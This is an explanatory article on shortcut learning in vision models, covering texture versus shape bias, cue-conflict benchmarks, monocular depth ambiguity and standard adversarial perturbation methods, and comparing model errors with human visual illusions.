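# How shortcut cues for texture, context, size and depth mislead vision models, and how the errors compare with human illusions

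## Cues, shortcuts, adversarial inputs and illusions

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as the name of the main object or the distance to each visible surface. Nearly all current vision models are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers (weights) tuned on example images. The judgement has to come from cues, which are measurable properties of an image that carry information about what is there or how far away it is. Stripes are a cue to a zebra, a keyboard is a cue that the small object beside it is a computer mouse, and a road that narrows towards the top of a photograph is a cue to distance.

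Cues are useful because they are usually right, but sometimes they mislead, either by accident (as with a striped sofa) or because somebody arranged the scene that way. Human vision also depends on cues, and psychologists have long collected pictures in which those cues mislead people. This makes it possible to compare the errors of vision models with human illusions.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

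Suppose a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels using 1,000 photographs of each. Grass appears in 950 of the cow pictures and 50 of the camel pictures, so the rule "grass means cow" classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 images correctly, or 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures its error. The loss does not depend on whether the network used the animal or the grass to reach its answer. Once the grass rule handles most of the images, little error remains to push the weights towards detecting horns and humps. The rule would also score about 95% on a random tenth of the photographs held back as a test, so the developer might not notice the problem until the network misclassifies a cow on a beach.

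In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many failures of this sort as shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. The cow on the beach is one of their examples. A more worrying one is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

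Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated shortcut learning in a toy experiment by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training image, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could therefore separate the two classes, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. The network scored well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the objects were moved to other positions, which showed that it had learned to use position. The training images contained nothing to indicate that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on the observer, so a rule is a shortcut only relative to what someone wanted the network to learn.

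It is less well understood why networks rely on one sufficient cue rather than another. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a paper on traces of the camera in vision models, draws on earlier experiments in which networks preferred simple features even when more informative but harder-to-learn ones were available. Geirhos and colleagues attribute ease of learning to the combination of the network's architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. They also argue that larger datasets do not solve the problem, since cows, for example, stand on grass in large datasets as well as small ones.

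Shortcuts can also be invisible to people. Any image can be split into spatial frequencies, from slow changes in brightness across the whole frame to the finest detail, and *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) describes classifiers that rely heavily on small sets of these frequencies. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, although existing interpretations share the requirement that it be easy to learn. In practice, experimenters identify shortcuts by changing one cue, holding the others fixed and checking whether the model's answer changes with it. The best-known version of this test uses cue-conflict images, in which two cues point to different answers.

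### Four kinds of model

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image in successive layers. Early layers respond to edges and spots, and later ones to larger combinations of these. Because the same filters are applied across the whole image, an object's position matters little, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the shortcut in the star-and-moon experiment.

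A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses self-attention to compute how much each patch should influence every other. Distant parts of the image can therefore affect one another from the first layer on. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that vision transformers typically need more data and computation because they have fewer built-in assumptions about space.

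A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. This makes it convenient for experiments with illusions, because a user can ask it which of two lines is longer. However, its answer may depend partly on what people have written about famous illusions, as well as on the image itself.

A monocular depth network estimates the distance of every pixel from one image. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of output. A metric network returns distances in real units such as metres. A relative network returns depth only up to an unknown scale, and sometimes an unknown shift. When both are unknown, if D is a valid answer, so is αD + β for any positive α and any β. Relative depth can still show that a chair is in front of a wall, but a robot cannot use it to work out how far to reach.

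These families overlap. Most recent depth networks have a vision transformer inside them, and at least one builds on a vision-language model.

### Distance from a single image

A toy car 40 centimetres long, two metres from the camera, fills the same part of a photograph as a real car four metres long at twenty metres. If everything in a scene were ten times larger and ten times farther away, the camera would record the same outlines. Estimating depth from one image is therefore an ill-posed problem, because many different scenes fit the same picture and choosing the likely one requires other information. The lens adds to the ambiguity, since a near object seen through a lens with a short focal length can look the same as a far object seen through one with a long focal length.

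The ambiguity of scale is a practical problem as well as a geometrical one. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blank wall, which may be one metre away or five. The team, based at the camera maker Insta360, tested 11 recent metric depth networks on 4,406 images of everyday scenes. They tested some networks both with and without the true camera parameters, making 18 evaluations in all. They counted an image as a failure when fewer than half of its pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Even in the best evaluation, the network failed on 7.7% of images, averaged over seven datasets. In 78.8% of all failures, the layout of the scene was right and only the overall scale was wrong. One set of test images paired photographs of the same table, bare and with objects on it. Adding the objects reduced the average scale error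 of 10 of the 11 networks. This fits the idea that networks infer scale from familiar things, but the objects also added texture and geometry, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these helped.

People can resolve depth ambiguities that a single photograph leaves open. With two eyes they can triangulate, and when they move, near things shift more than far ones. Brenner and Smeets (2018), in *Depth Perception*, stress that triangulation needs no assumptions about the world, whereas the pictorial depth cues in a still image, except that a visible object hides what lies behind it, depend on regularities that normally hold but occasionally do not. Each of these cues can mislead in its own way.

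| Pictorial depth cue | What the image shows | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One object hides part of another | The outlines show where each object ends; even then the cue gives only the order |
| Height in the image | Below the horizon, farther objects meet the ground higher up | The objects rest on the same ground, and the ground is fairly flat |
| Apparent size | A farther object covers less of the image | The object has its usual or expected size |
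| Texture gradient | Tiles or pebbles look smaller and denser farther off | The elements are similar in size and evenly or randomly spread |
| Linear perspective | Lines converge towards a point | The lines are parallel in the world |
| Cast shadow | A gap separates an object from its shadow | The shadow belongs to that object |
| Contrast | Distant things look paler | The air is equally hazy throughout, and the objects do not differ much in contrast themselves |
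| Blur | Things off the focal distance look soft | The edges are sharp in reality |

Shading, the change in brightness across a curved or tilted surface, is also a cue to shape. The cues overlap, and Sinauer's textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e* treats texture gradients and linear perspective as special combinations of relative size and relative height.

When people use height in the image to judge distance, they rely on the ground contact point, the place in the image where an object meets the ground. A tree reaches far higher in a photograph than the flower beside it, but people judge the two to be about equally far away because both meet the ground at about the same height in the image. The cue misleads when the contact point is hidden or the object is off the ground. Apparent size can affect judged distance even when the viewer doesn't know how big the object is. Brenner and Smeets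 report experiments in which people judged a large unfamiliar object to be nearer than a small one at the same place, presumably because they had some expectation about size.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. Write x for the image, y for the correct answer, f for the model and L for the loss. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

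$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The attacker makes the model's error as large as possible while keeping the size of the change at or below ε. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common limit is 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which most people would not notice. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

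To find an adversarial input, the attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and calculates how to change each pixel value to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. If gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with pixel value i, and δᵢ is the change to that value, then small changes raise the loss by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker maximises this sum by moving every value by ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ, which raises the loss by about ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so many invisible changes can add up to a large effect. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the rates at each one.

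An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a model err. Unlike a faint perturbation, it is visible, but it is confined to one region of the image. Attackers usually optimise a patch over many images and positions so that the same pattern works wherever it is placed.

Both definitions so far let the attacker edit the image file. A physical attack instead changes the scene or the camera, for example with a printed poster, a sticker on a car or a film over the lens. This is harder because the pattern must still work after printing, in daylight and from a moving viewpoint, and results from edited files may not apply.

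Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute the rates gᵢ directly from the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and must either send the model many queries and learn from the answers, or compute the input on a substitute model and hope that it works on the target. An adversarial input transfers when it succeeds on a system other than the one it was computed for. That system is normally another network, and whether adversarial inputs also transfer to people is a separate question.

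### Visual illusions

Yang and colleagues define a visual illusion as a systematic mismatch between the physical properties of a stimulus and the way a person perceives it. An occasional error, such as mistaking a coat for a person at a glance, does not qualify. In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length lie across a pair of converging lines, like sleepers on a railway track, and the bar nearer the point of convergence looks longer. The usual explanation is that the visual system treats the convergence as depth, and a bar that is farther away but covers the same width in the image would have to be longer. This inference is almost always correct outside such drawings.

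Brenner and Smeets observe that people who know that an assumption has failed may go on relying on it just as much. An illusion resembles a shortcut in this respect, but it is a fact about perception, which experimenters measure by having people match, compare or adjust what they see, whereas a model only produces an output. A single wrong output on an illusion picture could have many causes, so an error counts as illusion-like when it is in the same direction as people's errors and grows or shrinks with the same features of the drawing.

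### Three kinds of failure

A vision model can fail on an ordinary tourist photo of a cow on a beach, without any attacker, because it relies on a shortcut that doesn't hold in that setting. The natural measure of such failures is how often they occur in ordinary use.

Other errors occur when someone deliberately makes a cue conflict with the truth, for example by giving a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant or painting a receding corridor on a flat wall. The designer needs no access to the model and no optimisation, only a correct guess about which cue the model relies on. Because the designer changed that cue, the result is evidence about its effect on the model.

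An attacker can compute an adversarial pattern without knowing why it works, because the optimisation only has to find something that raises the loss. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples result at least partly from shortcut learning, because the tiny changes alter patterns that predict the object in the training data. That may well be right, but it does not identify the pattern in any given case. Suppose a patch on the back of a van makes a depth network place the van farther away. The patch might imitate the texture of distant road, obscure the ground contact point, or exploit some regularity that nobody has named, and the attack's success rate does not distinguish between these explanations. To show that the patch works through a particular cue, an experimenter has to change that cue alone, by hand, and get the same error.

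## Texture and shape in object recognition

For years the usual account of convolutional networks was that they recognise objects by shape, building wheels, windows and finally cars out of edges. Some results did not fit. Networks could still classify photographs after researchers had scrambled the layout, yet they did badly on line drawings, which keep an object's outline but lose its surface. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested shape directly against texture, and the claim that vision models have a texture bias goes back to their experiment. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network, and ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.)

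### The cue-conflict experiment

The team made its cue-conflict images by style transfer, which combines the layout of one picture with the surface appearance of another. The method uses a network that can already classify images. Each layer of such a network produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a certain pattern occurs at each position. Write Fᵢ(p) for the value of map i at position p. The software adjusts the pixels of a new image until its feature maps resemble those of the first picture, say a cat, which keeps the edges and parts in place. At the same time it makes certain sums resemble those of the second picture, say a patch of elephant skin:

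$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

These sums form the Gram matrix, which records which patterns tend to occur together but not where, because each sum runs over all positions. The altered photograph shows a cat with grey, wrinkled skin. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% for the original photograph and "Indian elephant" 64% for the altered one.

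The sources were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, each set divided equally among 16 categories such as bear, bottle, car and knife. Animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, the team often used pictures of many of the same object together, such as rows of bottles. They kept only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture, or 1,280 images in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so the analysis of bias used the other 1,200.

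Ten people saw the full set in a dark cabin. On each trial a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image for 300 milliseconds (200 according to the paper's appendix) and a noise pattern for 200. The noise was meant to limit further visual processing, since the networks processed each image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The experimenters told them there was no right or wrong answer.

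The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness" compared people with four networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten other participants, who were told to ignore shape and click the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

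The networks may rely on texture because it is enough to classify much of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small windows of the image. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. The team then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A BagNet with the same window size reached 10% when trained on this Stylized-ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it reached 79%, and its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% after training on ImageNet. The same architecture could therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, and Geirhos and colleagues attributed the texture bias to the training data.

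### Augmentation and training objective

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked whether shape is harder than texture for these networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on conflict images, labelled by shape in some runs and by texture in others. One image set consisted of large letters built from small copies of another letter, so that the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn the large letter. These results suggested that the texture bias came from something in ordinary ImageNet training.

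A large part of the answer was data augmentation, the practice of altering training images at random to give the network more variety. The standard recipe cuts out a random rectangle, sometimes as little as 8% of the photograph, and enlarges it to full size. A crop of a cat's flank keeps the fur and loses the outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tried. Colour distortion, blur and noise also raised it, and the effects added up:

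| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Centre crops | 16.3% | 41.1% | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Random crops with colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| The same, with crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| The same, with more frequent alterations and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

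The last network classified images by shape most of the time without training on any stylised images. It was also 5.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the first. Developers who choose a training recipe for its ImageNet accuracy may therefore also get more texture bias.

The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues tested several objectives that need no class labels, including SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0% after SimCLR training and 21.9% after ordinary training with labels. But SimCLR uses strong augmentation, and ordinary training with the same augmentation gave 40.4%. Changing the architecture also had little effect. Replacing convolution with a local form of attention gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching convolutional network.

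They also looked for shape information inside the networks. A simple classifier reading AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape in a conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%, compared with 6.25% by chance. Those layers kept much of the shape information, but later layers lost some of it and the final classification made little use of the rest.

Hermann and colleagues suggested making the variation in training images more like that in human visual experience. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) follows a similar idea and compares networks trained with and without a regime modelled on human visual development.

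### Removing one cue at a time

Cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, but not how much it needs either cue in an ordinary photograph, where they agree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and raise three objections to the original design. Style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour along with texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so a network that pools evidence from the whole image receives more evidence for texture than for shape. Finally, the human participants clicked icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

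A control experiment from 2018 gives the second objection some support. Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. People still favoured shape on these images, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. The team found the result hard to interpret because shape and texture were not clearly distinct in the images.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail while mostly keeping edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid of squares and shuffling them, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Each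 of the 20 participants saw only one version of any photograph and chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
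| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. With local shape disrupted, people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape.

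The 80% and 28% figures should be compared cautiously because the two alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have reduced the network's performance more. The shuffle also creates new edges between squares, which could cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape. Comparing people and networks under the same alteration avoids the problem of unequal strength, and the gap between them is very large.

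The shuffle result counts against the simplest version of texture bias. In an image 224 pixels wide, each square of the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels across. Nearly all patterns smaller than that would survive the shuffle, so a network that only counted them should lose little accuracy, apart from the effect of the seams. The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy, so it evidently uses larger structures too, although BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet with small patches alone.

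Training again made a large difference. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept under the local shuffle, while EfficientNet, a more recent design, did no better than the standard ResNet-50. The basic vision transformer was close to the ResNet-50 trained with the modern recipe. CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions, came closest to people.

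### Faults in the images and in the score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the original images and found that many do not present two clear cues. They compared how well networks recognized each category in the conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. Success with the "shape" cue correlated with success on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the overall outline was poorly represented. Success with the "texture" cue also correlated with success on pure shape images, which suggests that the texture cue contained shape information.

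The cues also differed in how easy they were to recognise. In one image, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keyboard is unrecognisable. But when Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the original images, the participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

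This makes the human score of 95.9% harder to interpret. Participants in the 2018 study recognised almost all the textures when they saw them alone, so the difficulty arose when style transfer merged them with another object. People who were told to click the texture but didn't may sometimes have been unable to tell what it was. The 22 raters answered a web survey that spread through personal contacts, so their exact percentages deserve less weight than laboratory measurements, but the gap of 36 points is hard to dismiss.

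A separate problem lies in the score. Suppose one model names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%, while another names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. Their shape biases are

$$\frac{8}{8+2} = 0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8$$

The two models have the same score, although the first gave an answer matching neither cue on 90% of the images and the second never did. The ratio can also rise because a model has become worse at recognising texture. In Hermann and colleagues' results, for example, a ResNet-50 trained to detect how a photograph had been rotated scored 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for the ordinary network. It gave barely more shape answers than the ordinary network (14.2% compared with 13.5%) but far fewer texture answers (29.8% compared with 48.2%). The gains from augmentation were more substantial, since shape answers more than tripled between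 the first and last rows of the earlier table.

Restricting the permitted answers distorts the result further. If a network's first three choices are rabbit, cat and dog, but the scoring allows only cat and dog, the recorded answer is "cat". Kim and colleagues report that, with all ImageNet classes available, convolutional networks named the shape on 4% of the original conflict images and the texture on 21%. With restricted answers, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all classes available and 40% with restricted answers, for the same networks and images.

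### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images that each contain one cue instead of mixing two objects. Ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglass and clock, appear as white contours on black, and ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry and cheetah, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. In a study, 66 people named the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87%. Agreement between raters was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

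The new score uses the network's full ranking of the ImageNet classes. If rᵢ is the position of the correct class for image i, then sensitivity to a cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

so a correct first choice counts 1, a correct second choice ½ and a correct hundredth choice 1/100. Shape and texture each get their own sensitivity. Dividing one by the sum of both gives a relative preference, which Kim and colleagues report beside the separate values.

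On this test, a standard ResNet-50 showed almost no preference between shape and texture, with a texture share of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the original images. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50, methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised shape preference. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with adversarial perturbations, raised shape bias on the original images but did not increase sensitivity to either shape or texture on the new ones. When the team stored networks' numbers with fewer bits, accuracy fell and shape bias on the original images rose, but sensitivity to both shape and texture fell on the new images.

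Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both texture and shape. Swin and CMT, which combine detail from small neighbourhoods before relating distant parts of the image, were more sensitive to shape than the basic vision transformer. Among convolutional networks, those with a larger receptive field, the region of the image that can affect one unit, were more sensitive to shape (correlation 0.94) and less sensitive to texture. These are correlations across a limited set of designs, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that they establish the cause.

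REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Because the cues never compete within an image, the test measures how well a network handles each one alone and calculates preference from the difference. The shape and texture scores also come from different categories, so the balance between them depends partly on which categories the team picked. When the team tried less distinctive categories, the shape-focused training methods no longer had a significant effect. The team defends the benchmark partly by showing that its results match what they expected each training method to do, but those expectations could be wrong. They rely on the same expectations when they criticize Burgert and colleagues' measure for not showing a rise in shape preference.

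### When texture predicts the answer

If training data cause texture bias, then changing how well texture predicts the class should change how much a network relies on it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this by laying an artificial texture over each photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Each class had its own texture, and the experimenters chose the probability p that the texture matched the object. Park and colleagues express the texture's reliability as the information it carries about the class. With K classes, this comes to

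$$\log_2 K - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2(K-1)$$

bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the uncertainty about whether texture and object match. For ten classes the information is zero at p = 0.1, where the texture is no better than a random guess, about 1.7 bits at p = 0.75 and 3.3 bits at p = 1.

In one set of experiments, Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of existing vision models, which they left unchanged, and tested it on images in which object and texture disagreed. They varied p, the share of training images in which texture matched the object. At p = 0.1, the classifier named the object correctly on 57% of the test images and chose the texture's class on 5%. At p = 0.75 the figures were 45% and 29%, and at p = 1 they were 11% and 86%. Counterexamples in a quarter of the training images therefore preserved most of the classifier's ability to use the object.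 Degrading the pictures while leaving texture perfectly predictive did not help, and the classifier named only 6% of objects correctly.

Training whole networks from the start made the problem worse. At p = 0.75 they already chose the texture on 75% of conflict images, compared with 7% at p = 0.1. When Park and colleagues continued training the p = 0.1 networks on images in which texture was a strong clue to the class, texture answers rose from 7% to 83% after one pass through the images. After 48 passes, every network chose the texture every time. A shape-based model adapted to a new dataset may therefore lose its reliance on shape if texture is a strong clue in the new data.

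A small vision transformer, which does not use convolution, also relied on the texture shortcut. On synthetic shapes with a highly predictive texture, it classified every image correctly when texture and shape agreed, but only 4% when they conflicted. Because the experimenters added the textures, the results show that a predictive texture can mislead a network, but they do not measure how predictive texture is in ordinary photographs.

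In some fields, networks should use texture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five sets of satellite and aerial images, and reducing texture substantially lowered its performance on all of them. Classes such as farmland and residential areas consist largely of repeated patterns, so a good classifier might be expected to rely on texture. On all but one of five medical datasets, removing colour hurt performance the most. The exception contained chest X-rays, which are already grey.

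Even in tasks that depend on texture, networks can use broad variation in brightness as a shortcut when the fine texture is better evidence. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that included classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split each image into spatial frequencies and found that the networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest ones, which carry shading and camera effects. Removing these from both training and test images improved accuracy by up to 10%, compared with 0.6% on CIFAR-10. Fog, which mainly alters the low frequencies, reduced the original networks' accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing those frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

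### Larger vision and vision-language models

Most vision-language models have a vision encoder that turns the image into numbers and a language model that uses those numbers and the user's text to write an answer. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the original conflict images to a wide range of these models. In one task the model picked from the 16 categories, and in the other it wrote a short description.

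In the multiple-choice task, shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Models that could do both tasks averaged a shape bias of 61.6% in multiple choice and 63.9% in descriptions. These scores are far above the 22% of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and well below the human 96%. The descriptions matched either the shape or the texture less often than the multiple-choice answers did, partly because some were too general to name a category.

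Much of the shape bias in vision-language models seems to come from the encoder, and it is less clear how much the language model adds. CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in many of the tested models, had a shape bias of about 60% without a language model. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 vision-language models with their own encoders. Two models had a significantly higher shape bias than their encoders, two had a significantly lower one, and the other seven did not differ significantly.

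Prompt wording had a clearer effect. Gavrikov and colleagues moved a model's shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by changing only the prompt, with little change in accuracy. Prompts that asked for texture often worked better than prompts that asked for shape. A single shape-bias score therefore doesn't fully describe a vision-language model, because both cues can be available to it and the prompt affects which one decides the answer.

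The commercial models in that study included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which their makers have since replaced with several newer generations, so the percentages don't measure current products. In more recent work on vision encoders, Kim and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and several DINOv2 models, which learn from images without captions. REFINED-BIAS showed a significant shape preference in every model, whereas the original conflict images gave a significant result for only one of the three OpenCLIP models. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that training vision networks with added language shifted their answers from texture towards shape on a conflict set made from a reduced version of ImageNet.

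DINOv2's results show that a model can prefer shape without being trained on captions. Captions may still help, but this is hard to tell because models trained with them usually also differ from older ImageNet networks in data, size and augmentation.

### What "texture bias" can still mean

Hermann and colleagues trained their own standard ResNet-50 and measured a shape bias of 19.5%, close to the original 22.1% from 2018. When style transfer puts one object's texture on another's shape, convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training usually give the texture's category if they give either. The term "texture bias" is accurate in that sense, but it does not mean that the networks contain no information about shape, or that convolution forces them to use texture, which Geirhos and colleagues had themselves denied.

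The later disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. In the 2018 experiment, many bottles together counted as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of a small bottle local shape. A network that responds to such an outline wherever it occurs could therefore look texture-biased in the 2018 experiment and dependent on local shape in theirs, even though it works the same way in both.

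Researchers still use the shape-bias score to measure how similar models are to people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), for example, treats a higher shape bias as closer alignment with human behaviour. Given the faults in the ratio, a higher score is convincing only if the number of correct shape answers has also risen. Any claim that a higher score makes a model harder to attack needs separate evidence.

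Claims of texture bias are most informative when they specify the network, the training recipe and the test. Whether relying on texture is a shortcut also depends on the task. A classifier that labels a cat as an elephant because the image shows it with elephant skin is using a shortcut, but the pattern of fields may be the best cue available for identifying farmland.

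## Attacks that work through texture

The elephant-skinned cat misleads networks through a texture that anyone can see. Faint adversarial perturbations might work by altering texture too fine for people to notice. The best-known experiment on the question supports only the weaker claim that many perturbations contain patterns that really do predict the class.

### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether a perturbation is meaningless noise that happens to upset one network, or whether it carries information about the class it imitates. Their experiment went as follows:

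1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
4. Label the perturbed image "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
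6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version the team chose the new class at random for each image. In another they used a fixed rule, so every dog image, for example, got the new class "cat". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
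| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives lower scores than random classes but stronger evidence, because a network that learned from the visible animals would call every dog in the test set a cat and get almost everything wrong. The network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that is also present in ordinary photographs. With random classes, the perturbation towards "cat" might also add a slight visible trace of a cat. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, who found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

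They call the patterns behind this result non-robust features. In their definition, a feature f turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

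Suppose a feature f averages 0.2 for cats (y = +1) and −0.2 for dogs (y = −1), and a permitted perturbation can move it by 0.5 in either direction. An attack can then lower the average of y·f(x) from 0.2 to −0.3, so that the feature favours the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a model from using such a feature, just as it doesn't discourage using the grass behind a cow, because both help predict the label.

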